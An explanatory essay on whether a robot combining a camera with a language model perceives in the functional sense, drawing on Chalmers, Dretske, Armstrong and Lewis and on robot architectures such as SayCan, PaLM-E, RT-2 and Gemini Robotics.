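# Can a robot with a language model see? Perception in the functional sense

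## What it means to ask whether such a robot sees

Perception is the process by which a person, an animal or possibly a machine takes in information about its surroundings through its senses and uses it. Engineers now build robots that combine a camera with a language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce text), and these robots can describe a room in fluent first-person sentences. Whether they perceive the room is a question for both engineering and the philosophy of mind. It has no agreed answer, partly because "to see" can mean several things.

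Someone asks a kitchen robot with a camera, a language model and an arm for the red mug. The robot turns its camera to the counter, says "I see a red mug" through its loudspeaker, picks up the mug and brings it over. There was a red mug on the counter, as the robot said, but it is open to doubt whether the word "see" describes what the robot did.

### Perception as a role and perception as an experience

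In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes two concepts of mind. Under the phenomenal concept, a mental state is a consciously experienced state, defined by how it feels. Under the psychological concept, a state is mental if it plays the right causal role in producing behaviour, or at least the right role in explaining it, and it matters little whether the state feels like anything. Chalmers thinks the two concepts cover different phenomena, so neither is the one correct concept of mind. Many everyday words express both. "Pain", for example, names both an unpleasant feeling and the state that bodily damage tends to produce and that makes a creature pull away.

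"Perception" also has a psychological and a phenomenal sense. In the psychological sense, a system perceives when it is sensitive to its environment in such a way that the resulting states help direct its further processing. In the phenomenal sense, perceiving involves a conscious experience of the thing perceived. To decide which sense of a word is dominant, Chalmers asks whether something could be a case of it without any particular feel. This is clearly possible for learning, since to learn is roughly to adapt to new circumstances. It is fairly clear for perception too, because most people can make sense of unconscious perception, though some would say that subliminal perception (where a stimulus affects someone who is not conscious of it) counts as perception only in a weakened sense. Chalmers regards the remaining dispute as terminological and recommends stating which sense one means.

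In the functional, or psychological, sense, a state counts as perception because of its causal role, which consists of what in the surroundings produces it and how it guides thought, speech and action. In the phenomenal sense, perception is conscious experience, so there has to be something it is like to see.

In people, conscious experience and the corresponding information processing usually occur together. Chalmers holds that in the human mind some such processing accompanies every conscious experience, and he thinks this is why ordinary language doesn't distinguish the two. Nobody has established a comparable link in robots. So a person who hears a robot say "I see a red mug" and wonders whether it *really* sees may be asking about the processing or the experience, and evidence about one may be worthless for the other.

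### Functionalism

The functional sense takes its name from functionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines this as the view that what makes a state a thought, a desire or a pain is its role in the system it belongs to, whatever the system is made of. That role consists of the state's causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. On a crude version of the view, pain is a state that bodily injury tends to cause. It tends to produce anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body and a desire for the state to end, and it leads to wincing or moaning unless a stronger desire prevents it.

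In humans, a certain kind of nerve activity may do all this. In an android, some state of its circuits might do it instead, and then the android would be in pain too. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, meaning that different materials can fill the same role. An early form of the doctrine, which Hilary Putnam developed in the 1960s, describes the mind with a table of rules, much like a computer program. Each rule has the form "if the machine is in state S<sub>i</sub> and receives input I<sub>j</sub>, it goes into state S<sub>k</sub> and produces output O<sub>l</sub>". The rules don't specify a material, so the same table can run on quite different hardware.

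The relation to other mental states matters because a belief leads to behaviour only together with desires and other beliefs. The behaviourists, whom the functionalists largely replaced, tried to define mental states by dispositions to behave, and they ran into cases like one in the encyclopedia, in which Gene believes that it is going to rain but leaves his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. The effects of whatever state the mug produces must likewise depend on the robot's other states, so that state need not lead to a reach or a sentence. It should lead to a reach when the robot has an instruction to fetch the mug, and to something else (a detour of the arm, say) when the instruction is to wipe the counter.

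A functionalist therefore has no reason to deny that the robot sees just because it is made of silicon and wire. To see, the robot must still have a state with the right role, and whether it does depends on how demanding that role is. Philosophers such as David Lewis have tried to specify what role a state must have to count as seeing.

One can also use the functional sense without being a functionalist about everything. Lewis and David Armstrong intended their analysis for all mental concepts, including experience. Chalmers accepts it for learning and memory, and perhaps for belief, but rejects it for experience. He argues that wondering whether someone is having a colour experience is different from wondering whether they are processing a stimulus in a certain way. Chalmers and Armstrong could still agree, on the same evidence, that the kitchen robot perceives in the functional sense, but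 they would disagree about whether there was anything more to ask about its perception.

### From light to speech

Between the light that leaves the mug and the sentence that leaves the loudspeaker, one can mark four stages.

1. Sensory registration: light falls on the camera's sensor, which turns it into a grid of numbers. Nothing yet stands for a mug. A patch of high red values could come from a mug, a tomato or a reflection in the kettle.
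2. Perception: some state represents a thing out there, such as a red object of a certain shape on the counter, left of the sink.
3. Cognition: the system combines this with the request and with general knowledge. The object fits the description, and the arm had better approach from the side with the handle.
4. Report: the language model produces the words.

The stages group causes by what they contribute. Engineers do not have to build a separate component for each stage, and they connect cameras to language models in several ways.

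At the first stage, the word "sensation" can mislead because it has two uses. Sometimes it means the mere uptake of a signal, and sometimes the felt quality of sensing, such as the redness of red. Chalmers acknowledges both uses, but he finds the felt one more central and suggests treating sensation as the phenomenal counterpart of perception. Using one word for both makes it easy to move from "the robot has sensors" to "the robot has sensations". It is safer to call the uptake "sensory registration" and the quality "felt sensation". A camera plainly has sensory registration, as does the light meter in an old film camera, but whether either has felt sensation is a separate question.

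A correct report shows that the fourth stage took place, but not that the second did. The person in the kitchen asked for "the red mug", and counters often have mugs on them, so even with the lens cap on, a language model could produce "I see a red mug" from the request alone and be right by luck.

In *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem* (2025), the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert imagines Alice, who has gone blind and wears sunglasses with software that continuously describes the scene in her ear. She asks a friend about her new hairdo and remarks on the lurid sunset. Her remarks are correct, and they would have been different if the scene had been different, which philosophers call counterfactual dependence, so they are not just lucky guesses. But she received only sentences about the scene. Schubert is concerned with felt experience, and he concludes that outward behaviour cannot settle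 whether someone has it, so one must at least examine what happens inside them.

In the example, the software in Alice's glasses worked out from the light that the friend had a new hairdo. If anything perceived the hairdo in the functional sense, it was the software, or Alice and the glasses together. Alice's own part was closer to listening. Similarly, if one program in a robot describes the counter in words and the language model receives only those words, the robot as a whole may well perceive the mug even if the language model, which produces the word "I", does not.

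Schubert admits in a note that spoken descriptions would serve Alice poorly for grasping things, and suggests something like beeps that signal proximity. A robot that also has to fetch the mug needs far more exact information to close its gripper on the handle than "a red mug near the sink" provides. A successful grasp is therefore better evidence of the second stage than the sentence is, although the state that steers the arm may not be the one that leads to the words.

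An output can follow the world reliably, without depending on anyone's description of it, and still fall short of seeing. *Sensation and Perception*, by the philosopher Fred Dretske (1981), describes a device that tells learner drivers when to change gear. A speedometer registers speeds from 0 to 99 miles an hour, and a converter sounds one of four tones: the lowest from 0 to 14, the next from 15 to 24, the third from 25 to 49 and the highest from 50 up. If all 100 speeds are equally likely, the pointer carries log<sub>2</sub> 100 bits of information, a little over 6.6. The third tone narrows the possibilities to 25 of the 100, so it carries log<sub>2</sub>(100/25), or 2 bits. The device discards the rest of the information and gains a primitive classification, since it treats 32 and 43 miles an hour as the same.

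Dretske denies that the device sees or knows anything about the car's speed, even though the third tone is always right. He thinks a perceiving system must sort a rich signal into categories, but that this is not enough. One thing the device lacks, in his view, is the ability to learn. Its pointer registers the difference between 32 and 43, but the device can't change its converter to respond to that difference. A robot with a circuit that triggered "I see a red mug" whenever enough red pixels clustered together would be in much the same position.

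### Seeing the mug and seeing that it is a mug

Even if the second stage occurs, "I see a red mug" is ambiguous, because seeing a thing differs from seeing that something is so. Dretske drew this distinction in *Seeing and Knowing* (1969), and Schwartz (2022), in *Simple Remembering*, calls it a staple of the philosophy of perception. Özbak (2021), in *Ignorance, Blindness, and How to Tell Them Apart*, explains it with a flat tyre. A driver sees that the tyre is flat, which requires knowing what shape a tyre should have. His three-year-old daughter, who has no concept of a tyre, also sees the flat tyre, but she does not see that it is flat. Özbak calls her failure ignorance; it would be blindness if she failed to see the tyre.

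Dretske calls seeing a thing "non-epistemic" or "simple" seeing. In the part of his definition reproduced in a forum post titled *Dretske on seeing*, S visually differentiates D from its immediate environment, and this consists in D's looking some way to S, different from what surrounds it. *The Resistance of the Given* (Altobrando, 2023) quotes the other part, in which S's seeing D does not entail, for any proposition P, that S believes P. For example, one can see a friend without identifying her, though one normally does identify her.

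Whether someone simply sees a thing also doesn't depend on how the thing is described. Butterfill, in *Lecture 03*, treats this as the key characteristic of simple seeing. If the mug is the present that Anna bought for her father, then whoever sees the mug sees the present, even if they have never heard of Anna. Seeing the mug doesn't mean they see *that* it is a present.

Dretske (1981) explains the difference between sensory experience and belief by how each carries information. Someone who is told that a cup has coffee in it learns nothing else about the cup. A photograph cannot convey the same fact without also showing roughly how much coffee there is and the size and shape of the cup. Sensory experience is rich like the photograph, while belief is selective like the statement, though Dretske does not mean that there are pictures in the head. Someone who glances at a playground may see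 all 27 children but believe only that there were a lot of them.

The robot's sentence is a statement that classifies something as red and as a mug, and it can be false, so at best it is evidence that the robot sees *that* there is a red mug. Whether the robot sees the mug in the way the girl sees the tyre depends on whether anything in the machine separates the mug from the counter and carries its position and shape, along with much else that nobody asked about. We can't tell this from the sentence. A robot whose training never included mugs might single one out well enough to steer around it without having a word for it.

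We should not yet credit the robot with simple seeing exactly as Dretske defines it, because for him "looking some way" to someone is a matter of experience. People with blindsight respond correctly to things in front of them while insisting that they cannot see them. According to *perceptual experience and perceptual knowledge*, Dretske describes them as getting information about objects without seeing the objects. A purely functional version of simple seeing has to leave out this experience and require only a state that differentiates the mug from its surroundings and makes information about it available for use.

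One of Dretske's conditions still applies to seeing in this thinner sense. He holds that a system that cannot know cannot see, because a structure counts as a sensory representation only if it supplies information to something that could make cognitive use of it. So a camera on a tripod that writes images to a disk does not see the mug, but the kitchen robot might.

McGinn, in *Seeing as Knowing*, argues that seeing is itself a type of knowing and requires no judgement. He would presumably say that the girl has visual knowledge of the tyre and merely lacks the word. *Does Perceiving Entail Knowing?*, by contrast, describes a case in which someone sees *that* something is so without believing it. A giant mechanical rabbit comes into the room, and the narrator sees that it is there but reasonably disbelieves it, given what he takes his situation to be. A robot could end up in a similar state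 if its visual component picked out the mug but its instructions stated that the counter was empty, and the language model followed the instructions. So a robot's failure to report something does not prove that it failed to perceive it.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement about the kitchen robot is about what to add to this thin description. Some people who think causal role is what counts may be content if the mug produces a matching state that guides speech and movement. Others in this group ask for more, for instance that the robot represent the mug as the same red when the evening light turns everything orange, and that it do so without relying on reasoning about mugs. People also disagree about whether the arm and wheels merely use what the camera delivers, or whether moving around and finding out how the view changes is part of seeing.

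Those who hold that seeing requires experience will say that all of this describes a useful capacity that shouldn't be called seeing. Also, when a robot says "I see a red mug," the sentence may come from a state that the mug caused, or it may be what a language model tends to produce when the conversation is about mugs. To find out which, someone has to interfere with the camera and check whether the words change.

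## How a camera is connected to a language model

Interfering with the camera can change what the robot says only if information from the image reaches the language model. A language model works on text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), replaces each token with a vector (a long list of numbers), and uses these vectors to calculate how likely each possible next token is. A camera produces a grid of brightness values, so engineers have to convert the image into a form the model can use. They can have another program describe the image in words, or they can turn the image into vectors and insert these among the token vectors. They can also train a model that receives image vectors so that it outputs motor commands, which lets the image help steer the arm.

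### Captions

In a caption pipeline, light from the mug reaches the camera's sensor, and the camera passes its grid of numbers to an object recogniser. This is a neural network that finds and names things in images. The recogniser writes a line such as "red mug, sponge, kettle", and another program pastes it into the language model's input, next to the person's request. The language model continues the text with "I see a red mug", or with the name of a skill such as "pick up the red mug". If it names a skill, a separate control program carries it out.

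*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) describes robots of this type built at Google. They used existing language models without further training, with a few worked examples in the input. As the robot acted, other components kept adding text to the input, such as a list of the objects present or whether the last action had succeeded. The language model could also output questions about the scene. In these experiments a person answered them, although another model could have done so.

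The added text helped in a simulation where a robot arm had to arrange blocks and bowls while the researchers added random noise to its camera image and movements. When the language model received only the list of objects, the arm put the blocks in the bowls of matching colour in 56% of 50 attempts. This rose to 70% when the model also received reports of success and failure, and to 82% when a description of which parts of the task were already done replaced those reports. Scripted modules wrote all this text, so the results show how much reports about a scene help a language model, but don't test whether a recogniser could produce them from a real camera.

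SayCan, a slightly earlier Google system, is a related case, but its language model received even less. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a kitchen robot a repertoire of skills, each with a short label such as "find a sponge". The language model scored how well each label would serve as the next step, given the instruction and the steps so far. Separately, a value function (a network trained by trial and error to estimate whether an action will work) used the robot's current observation to score how likely each skill was to succeed. The system multiplied the two scores and ran the winner:

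chosen skill = arg max<sub>π</sub> p(c<sub>π</sub> | s, ℓ<sub>π</sub>) · p(ℓ<sub>π</sub> | i)

Here i is the instruction, ℓ<sub>π</sub> is the label of skill π, s is the current state of the robot and its surroundings, and c<sub>π</sub> is the event that the skill succeeds.

Suppose the robot is facing the fridge and the mug is out of view. The language model gives "pick up the red mug" 0.6 and "find the red mug" 0.3. The value functions give picking up 0.1 and finding 0.9, because there is nothing to pick up yet. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for the mug. Once the mug is in front of the camera, the value for picking it up rises, and the list of past steps given to the language model now includes "find the red mug".

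Ahn and colleagues tested the robot on 101 tasks and found that the value functions nearly doubled its performance compared with versions that lacked this link to the scene. They describe the robot as the language model's "hands and eyes", but "eyes" overstates the connection, because the language model never receives a description of the counter. The camera image affects a separate score, and the language model receives only the label of the winning skill. If someone had asked it what was on the counter, it would have had little information to use except the request.

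### Seeing the mug and being told of it

The language model in a caption pipeline receives a description that changes with the scene. It is in the same position as Schubert's Alice, whose glasses describe her surroundings in her ear. If the description leaves out which way a mug's handle points, she can't work it out by reasoning, and a wrong description sounds just like a correct one. Likewise, if the recogniser labels a tomato "red mug", the language model can check the label only against general knowledge about kitchens.

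One could object that early visual areas in the brain also pass processed signals to later ones, and we don't normally say that the later areas are merely "told" about the world. On this view, a caption is just a signal in an unusual code, and the recogniser and the language model perceive together. This seems a fair point about the robot as a whole. It is a weaker argument that the language model perceives on its own, because a caption is already a finished statement that there is a red mug, and later stages can't get from it anything it omits.

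### Visual tokens

The second design does not use the statement. Suppose the camera image is 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. A program cuts it into square patches of 14 by 14 pixels. This gives 16 patches along each side and 256 in total, each holding 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. A mug 40 pixels wide and high spans three or four patches in each direction, and its handle may be narrower than one patch.

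A vision encoder then turns the 256 patches into 256 vectors. The usual encoder, a Vision Transformer, first converts each patch into a vector that also encodes the patch's position. Each layer then adjusts every vector using information from the others. After a few layers, the vector for a plain red patch can include information about the rim above it and the handle beside it.

These vectors often differ in length from the language model's word vectors, so a step called the projection converts them. In the simplest case, the projection multiplies each vector by a table of learned numbers and adds a fixed vector. The language model then receives one sequence containing vectors for the words of the request, 256 vectors for the image and perhaps vectors for more words. From this sequence it produces "I see a red mug" one token at a time.

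Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *PaLM-E*, applied this method to robots. They write the vector at position i of the input as

x<sub>i</sub> = γ(w<sub>i</sub>), if position i holds a text token

x<sub>i</sub> = φ<sub>j</sub>(O<sub>j</sub>)<sub>i</sub>, if position i belongs to observation O<sub>j</sub>

The function γ looks up the vector for the token w<sub>i</sub> in a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. The encoder φ<sub>j</sub> turns an observation, such as a camera image, into several vectors of the same length. For an image I, it consists of a Vision Transformer φ̃ followed by a projection ψ, so that φ(I)<sub>i</sub> = ψ(φ̃(I)<sub>i</sub>). If the input fills the first n positions, the probability of the text that follows is a product over its tokens:

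p(w<sub>n+1</sub>, …, w<sub>L</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>) = ∏<sub>l=n+1…L</sub> p<sub>LM</sub>(w<sub>l</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>l−1</sub>)

The language model p<sub>LM</sub> processes an image patch exactly as it processes a word, so every token of the answer can draw on every patch. If the person asks which way the handle points, the relevant vectors are still in the input, and no other program needs to have included the handle in a description of the image.

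This brings the language model closer to seeing than a caption does. The vision encoder is still a separate component, often trained earlier for another purpose, and could be compared to the software in Alice's glasses. But the language model, not the encoder, produces the first sentence about a mug anywhere in the machine.

Vectors alone aren't enough, though. It also matters where they come from and how much of the scene they preserve. In one experiment, Driess and colleagues replaced the image with vectors computed from the true state of a simulated table, which can include each object's position, size and colour. With these vectors, a pre-trained language model got 96.3% on questions about whether objects were on the left, on the right or in the centre, compared with 70.7% with image patches, even after the encoder had trained on a wide mixture of data. The higher score came from a ready-made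 list of facts supplied as vectors.

Patches also differ from objects. As Driess and colleagues point out, a Vision Transformer's output is arranged as a grid, which doesn't separate the mug from the counter. They compared it with an encoder that learns, without labels, to sort a scene into "slots" for separate objects. With 320 training examples for each of two planning tasks, the slot encoder gave success rates of 82.5% and 76.2%. The grid encoder gave 30.6% and 32.9% when trained on that robot's data alone, but 74.1% and 74.6% when trained on the wide mixture. A built-in division into objects evidently helps when data are scarce, but varied data can largely make up for not having one.

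For this robot's kitchen tasks, PaLM-E received the person's instruction, the steps taken so far and then the words "I see", followed by the image vectors. From this input it generated the next step. The researchers had written "I see" into the template, so the words appeared whatever the camera showed.

### From the image to the hand

PaLM-E produced a short text instruction, and a separate program used that instruction and the camera image to work out how to move the arm. In the tabletop tests, PaLM-E issued one instruction per second and the other program issued five movement commands per second.

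A vision-language-action model takes in images and an instruction and outputs motor commands. RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, writes movements as tokens. Three numbers describe how far the gripper should shift, three how it should turn, and one how far it should open. RT-2 divides the range of each into 256 steps and uses the number of the step. If the sideways shift could run from 5 centimetres left to 5 centimetres right, each step would cover about 0.4 millimetres. An eighth token marks whether the task is finished.

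To fetch the mug, RT-2 receives the image vectors and the words "pick up the red mug", and produces eight tokens where a captioning model would produce words. A program converts the tokens back into distances and angles, and the arm moves a little. The camera then takes another image, and the cycle repeats until the gripper has the mug. RT-2 trained on images and text from the web and on recordings of robots, so the same network can answer a question about a picture or steer the gripper.

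Producing each small movement token by token is slow, and the steps make it coarse. π0.5, a model that the company Physical Intelligence presented in 2025, therefore adds a smaller network called an action expert, which works with continuous numbers. It starts from random numbers A<sub>0</sub>, which stand for a short stretch of movement, and improves them in several passes:

A<sub>τ+δ</sub> = A<sub>τ</sub> + δ · v(A<sub>τ</sub>, o)

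Here o stands for the images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions, and v is the correction the action expert has learned to make. With ten passes, δ is 0.1, and τ runs from 0 to 1. After the last pass, the numbers that started out random describe a smooth reach towards the handle.

π0.5 still uses tokens for part of its training, and in use it first writes a small sub-task in words, such as "pick up the mug". The action expert then draws on the vision-language model's internal processing of the same images. The words and the movement thus share much of their visual processing, although separate sets of learned numbers produce them in the end.

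### One model to talk and another to steer

Other robots separate the two more sharply. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system with two models. An "orchestrator" talks with the user, breaks the task into steps and judges when each step is complete. It uses the second model, the action model, as a tool and sends it instructions in ordinary language. If the user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator might look up the weather and then send "pack the rain jacket into the luggage", which the action model turns into movement.

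Google DeepMind kept the division between a reasoning model and an action model in its 2026 robots. Parada (2026) describes both in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. The reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, observes the room, talks with people and tracks progress, and the action model can control a whole humanoid. In one demonstration, the humanoid Apollo 2 walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a green bin on a bottom shelf.

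Google DeepMind's model cards, which are short technical descriptions, show how fully reasoning and action can be divided between models. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) lists text, images, video and audio as inputs, and only text as output. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) covers a smaller action model that can run on the robot itself. The model takes in text, images and the robot's joint readings, and outputs only robot actions, as numbers. The card recommends combining action models with a reasoning model for safety.

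In a kitchen robot that combined these two models, ER 2 would receive the request and video of the counter. It would produce the sentence "I see a red mug" for the loudspeaker, which the action model could not do. Because ER 2 could not move the gripper itself, it would also send the instruction "pick up the red mug" to the action model, which would find the mug in its own images and close the gripper on it.

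In this robot, therefore, one model produces the words "I see" and another guides the hand. Both receive images, and the talking model needs to pass only a few words to the steering model. Those words specify which object to fetch, but the steering model has to locate it from its own visual input. Either model can be wrong while the other is right. The talking model might describe the mug correctly while the gripper closes on the kettle, or call the mug a bowl while the hand grasps it perfectly. Evidence about one model's visual states isn't automatically evidence about the other's, which limits what the spoken report can reveal.

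The separation isn't always this clear. The action model in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* has a "thinking" mode, in which it writes text before it acts. In one sample, it names the next step as picking up a purple water bottle with the right hand, then describes the motions of the arms and wrists. This text becomes part of the model's input, so it can influence the movement that follows. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that the mode sizably improved performance on tasks with several steps. The text is much more directly connected to the robot's movement than anything the orchestrator says through a loudspeaker, but it may not describe everything that shaped the movement.

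*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the latest version on 10 November 2026 as Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, the platform again pairs a model that plans from instructions and camera video with one that generates the movement commands. Apollo 2 robots reportedly used it to assemble car components in several Mercedes-Benz factories with a 96% success rate.

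### What training changes and what stays fixed

All these networks consist of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Each kind of training data teaches something different. A language model learns from text what mugs are for and what people say about them. Images with labels or captions connect the look of a mug with the word "mug". Robot data, which pair camera images and instructions with the movements recorded alongside them, connect the look of a mug with reaching for it.

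In SayCan and Inner Monologue, the language model was trained on text and then left unchanged, while separate networks learned the robot's skills. PaLM-E combined text and robot data in training, but only 8.9% of its full training mixture came from robot tasks, and most of the rest was images and text from the internet. Training scored only the text PaLM-E produced, so it never had to predict an image.

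Driess and colleagues also tried freezing the language model, which means leaving its weights unchanged and training only the parts that feed images into it. On a standard test of questions about pictures, a 12-billion-parameter version scored 70.3 with the language model frozen and 76.2 with the whole model trained. Weights trained only on text could therefore process images well, provided that the encoder was trained to produce suitable vectors. Training the whole model also made it worse at generating language. The smallest PaLM-E lost 87.3% of its performance, though the largest lost only 3.9%.

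The model that produces language and the model that controls the robot's movements may start from the same weights. Google DeepMind (2025) built both of its 1.5 models from the Gemini family, then trained them on different data for different roles. In the 2026 generation, ER 2 builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash, while On-Device 2 builds on the smaller Gemma models and was trained on images, text, and robot sensor and action data. Even if both receive the same picture of the counter, there is no reason to assume they represent the mug in the same way.

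During ordinary use, the weights of all these models stay fixed, and only the input changes: the conversation, the latest images and the readings from the joints. If the robot calls a dark red mug black and someone corrects it, the correction becomes part of the text and can affect the next answer. The correction is lost when that text is gone, unless the engineers have arranged to store it. A lasting change in how the model handles images requires more training. Google DeepMind can adapt On-Device 2 to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, but engineers do this between periods of use.

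This complicates Dretske's complaint that the device telling drivers when to change gear could not learn to respond to differences its converter ignored. Unlike that device, the kitchen robot learned its way of sorting images. While it is fetching the mug, however, its weights are as fixed as the device's converter, and it can learn only through what is added to its input.

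## The view that seeing is a matter of causal role

On this view, a state counts as seeing because of its causal role. David Armstrong and David Lewis both tried to say what that role is, and their accounts provide most of the case for saying that the kitchen robot sees.

### Perceiving as coming to believe

Armstrong, in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), treats perception as the acquiring of beliefs about the physical world through the senses. When a person turns round and sees the mug, light from it causes her to acquire the belief that there is a red mug by the sink. This applies his general account of the mind to perception. Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Materialism, Then and Now*, quotes the account's central formula: a mental state is "a state of the person apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour". Some mental states, including perceptions, are also apt to result from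 a certain sort of stimulus.

The account does not require the belief to come with any particular feeling. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Perception*, Armstrong thought that perception and sensation are only contingently connected. A driver on a motorway whose mind has wandered still sees the road, because he keeps acquiring beliefs about it through his eyes. On this account people with blindsight perceive too, whereas Dretske thought they only get information about objects they don't see.

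The obvious objection is that we don't always believe what we see. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length appear unequal. Someone who has measured them doesn't come to believe that one is longer, but it still looks longer. Armstrong's reply was that perception can consist in acquiring an *inclination* to believe, which stronger beliefs can override. If she hadn't known about the illusion, she would have believed that the lines differed. By the same reasoning, a robot told in its instructions that the counter is empty could still perceive the mug, if it would have treated the mug as being there without those instructions.

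But this reply makes the account too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* describes a totally deaf person who is told that music is playing next door. He is disposed to believe it, but he hears nothing. So the disposition needs the right kind of basis, presumably one that involves sense organs or something that does the same job. The language model in a caption pipeline is in the deaf person's position, since a line of text disposes it to "believe" that the mug is there.

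It then matters whether a camera does the same job as an eye, and the phrase "by means of the senses" doesn't help much to decide this. *Is Seeing, Believing?*, a dissertation on Armstrong, charges that his definition is circular. The worry is understandable, because we naturally explain a sense as something we perceive with. The functionalist needs to describe the link between scene and state without already using the idea of perceiving.

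### Lewis and the prosthetic eye

In *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, Lewis (1980) asks what it takes to see at all, leaving aside the harder question of what it takes to see a particular thing. He starts from the idea that someone sees if and only if the scene before their eyes causes matching visual experience.

A visual experience matches the scene to the extent that its content is correct. Nothing in the head has to resemble the mug. The content is roughly what the experience tends to make the person believe. But Sherlock Holmes will believe more than Watson from the same experience, and someone who suspects a trick will believe less than either, so Lewis counts only what almost anyone would come to believe, whatever they thought beforehand. If there is lipstick on the rim of the mug, Holmes may conclude that a visitor has called, but the content includes only the presence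 of something red, not the visit. Much of the content also concerns the viewer's own position, for instance that the red thing is in front of *me*.

The simple formula fails in cases that Lewis calls veridical hallucination, where the experience is correct but the person doesn't see. In one, a blind man has electrodes in his brain and a light meter on his head. Whenever the average brightness in front of him passes a threshold, the electrodes give him an experience of one particular landscape. By chance, he is facing such a landscape on a bright day. The scene causes a matching experience, but he still doesn't see it.

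Lewis thinks the strange route from the scene to the experience doesn't disqualify the bad cases, because some good cases have a strange route too. He imagines a prosthetic eye made of a television camera, a computer, and electrodes in the brain. The computer uses the camera's signal to produce visual experience that matches the scene. Lewis has no doubt that people with perfected devices of this sort would see. He also imagines discovering that a minority of us have digital visual systems while everyone else's are analogue, and nobody would conclude from this that the minority had been blind all along.

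He admits some prosthetic eyes are more convincing than others. It seems better if the computer is inside the body than in a knapsack, and better in a knapsack than in a fixed installation linked by radio. It also seems better if the device has no part with a will of its own that cooperates because it wants to. He suspects these preferences only reflect how closely a device resembles a natural eye, and he finds even the least convincing devices convincing enough.

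The man with the light meter lacks counterfactual dependence. Had there been an equally bright car park in front of him, he would have had the same experience of a landscape. Reliability over time is not necessary for seeing. Suppose a prosthetic eye has a loose wire and mostly produces meaningless splotches. When the wire happens to touch its contact, the wearer sees perfectly well, even if this happens only once.

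Lewis therefore considers a large class of scenes that might have been before the eyes, divided into many subclasses that don't overlap. If E(s) is the experience that scene s would cause, the person sees when the actual scene causes a matching experience and two conditions hold:

1. for every scene s in the large class, E(s) closely matches s;
2. if s and t belong to different subclasses, E(s) differs from E(t).

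The second condition is needed because a person's experience can match the scene even when she cannot tell one scene from another. In pitch darkness, every scene produces the same experience, which is correct as far as it goes, but Lewis regards seeing as a capacity to discriminate. Both conditions allow for degrees, since the class can be larger or smaller, the subclasses more or fewer, and the match closer or looser, so borderline cases are likely. The conditions do not have to hold for every conceivable scene. A powerful laser shone into a person's eyes would blind her instantly, but she can see now if there is no laser.

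### What "experience" means in the definition

Lewis defines seeing in terms of visual experience, which he characterises by its typical causal role. It depends on the scene, and the subject's beliefs about the scene depend partly on it. A functionalist can substitute this description for the term, so that seeing requires a state that varies with the scene in the right way and shapes what the system takes to be there. If visual experience had to be felt, a robot without feeling would fail Lewis's test.

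Someone like Chalmers, who thinks no causal role captures experience, will say this changes the subject. Lewis is more cautious than the substitution suggests. He considers a person with a *substitute* for visual experience, which either plays the role imperfectly or isn't the kind of state that normally plays it in human beings. He finds it unclear whether such a person would see, so he offers his conditions as sufficient for seeing, not as necessary. Whatever state the mug produces in the robot would be a substitute of this kind.

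In Lewis's prosthetic eye example, the camera and computer also send their signals to a human brain, and no one doubts that the person can have beliefs. The kitchen robot has a camera and computer but no brain. The example therefore shows that the front end of a visual system can be artificial. To extend this to the rest of the system, a functionalist has to appeal to multiple realisation and argue that something in the robot plays the causal role of belief.

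### The censor

Lewis ends with a case he calls hard. A person's eye works normally, and the scene causes a matching experience. But a censor is standing by, ready to produce exactly that experience if the scene were any different. As things are, it doesn't need to act. Lewis concludes that the person doesn't see, because she couldn't have told this scene from any other and the match is a lucky accident.

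Le Catt (1982), in *Censored Vision*, replies that this is plainly a case of seeing and reports that most people consulted agree. (Philosophers usually take the name to be Lewis's pseudonym.) Le Catt proposes to repair the account by examining the causal chain one link at a time. The actual scene S<sub>0</sub> produces an intermediate state I<sub>0</sub>, such as a signal in the optic nerve, which produces the experience E<sub>0</sub>. With a different scene S<sub>1</sub>, the signal would have been I<sub>1</sub>. Now suppose that I<sub>1</sub> had occurred while everything before it stayed as it actually was. The censor, having already cleared the real scene, would have stayed idle, and I<sub>1</sub> would have led to a different experience, E<sub>1</sub>.

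Each link is therefore sensitive to the one before, although the experience as a whole is not sensitive to the scene. Le Catt calls this stepwise dependence and accepts it as an alternative to direct dependence. The person counts as seeing on this account only because the censor is separate from the mechanism that produces the experience. If the censor were built into that mechanism, Le Catt expects that it would be unclear whether the person sees.

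Lewis's criteria are hard to apply. Lewis himself admitted in a later postscript that he had misapplied them to some of his examples, as Trimmer (2004) notes in *An information theoretic approach to veridical hallucination*. Trimmer proposes to sharpen the criteria with information theory, which Dretske also used for his gear-change device.

### Swapping the mug, covering the lens, replaying a recording

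Lewis's conditions can be tested in the kitchen. Suppose someone replaces the red mug with a blue bowl and repeats the request word for word. In a caption pipeline, the recogniser should output "blue bowl, sponge, kettle", and the language model's answer should change with it. Even a recogniser that can identify only 20 kinds of object can produce 2<sup>20</sup> different lists, or just over a million, so there are many subclasses. But these subclasses differ only in which kinds of object are present, so the list stays the same if someone turns the mug so that its handle faces the wall.

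A model that receives visual tokens could register the turned handle. The natural test for a vision-language-action model is to slide the mug five centimetres to the left and see whether the gripper follows. In SayCan, by contrast, the swap could affect the choice of the next skill only through the value functions.

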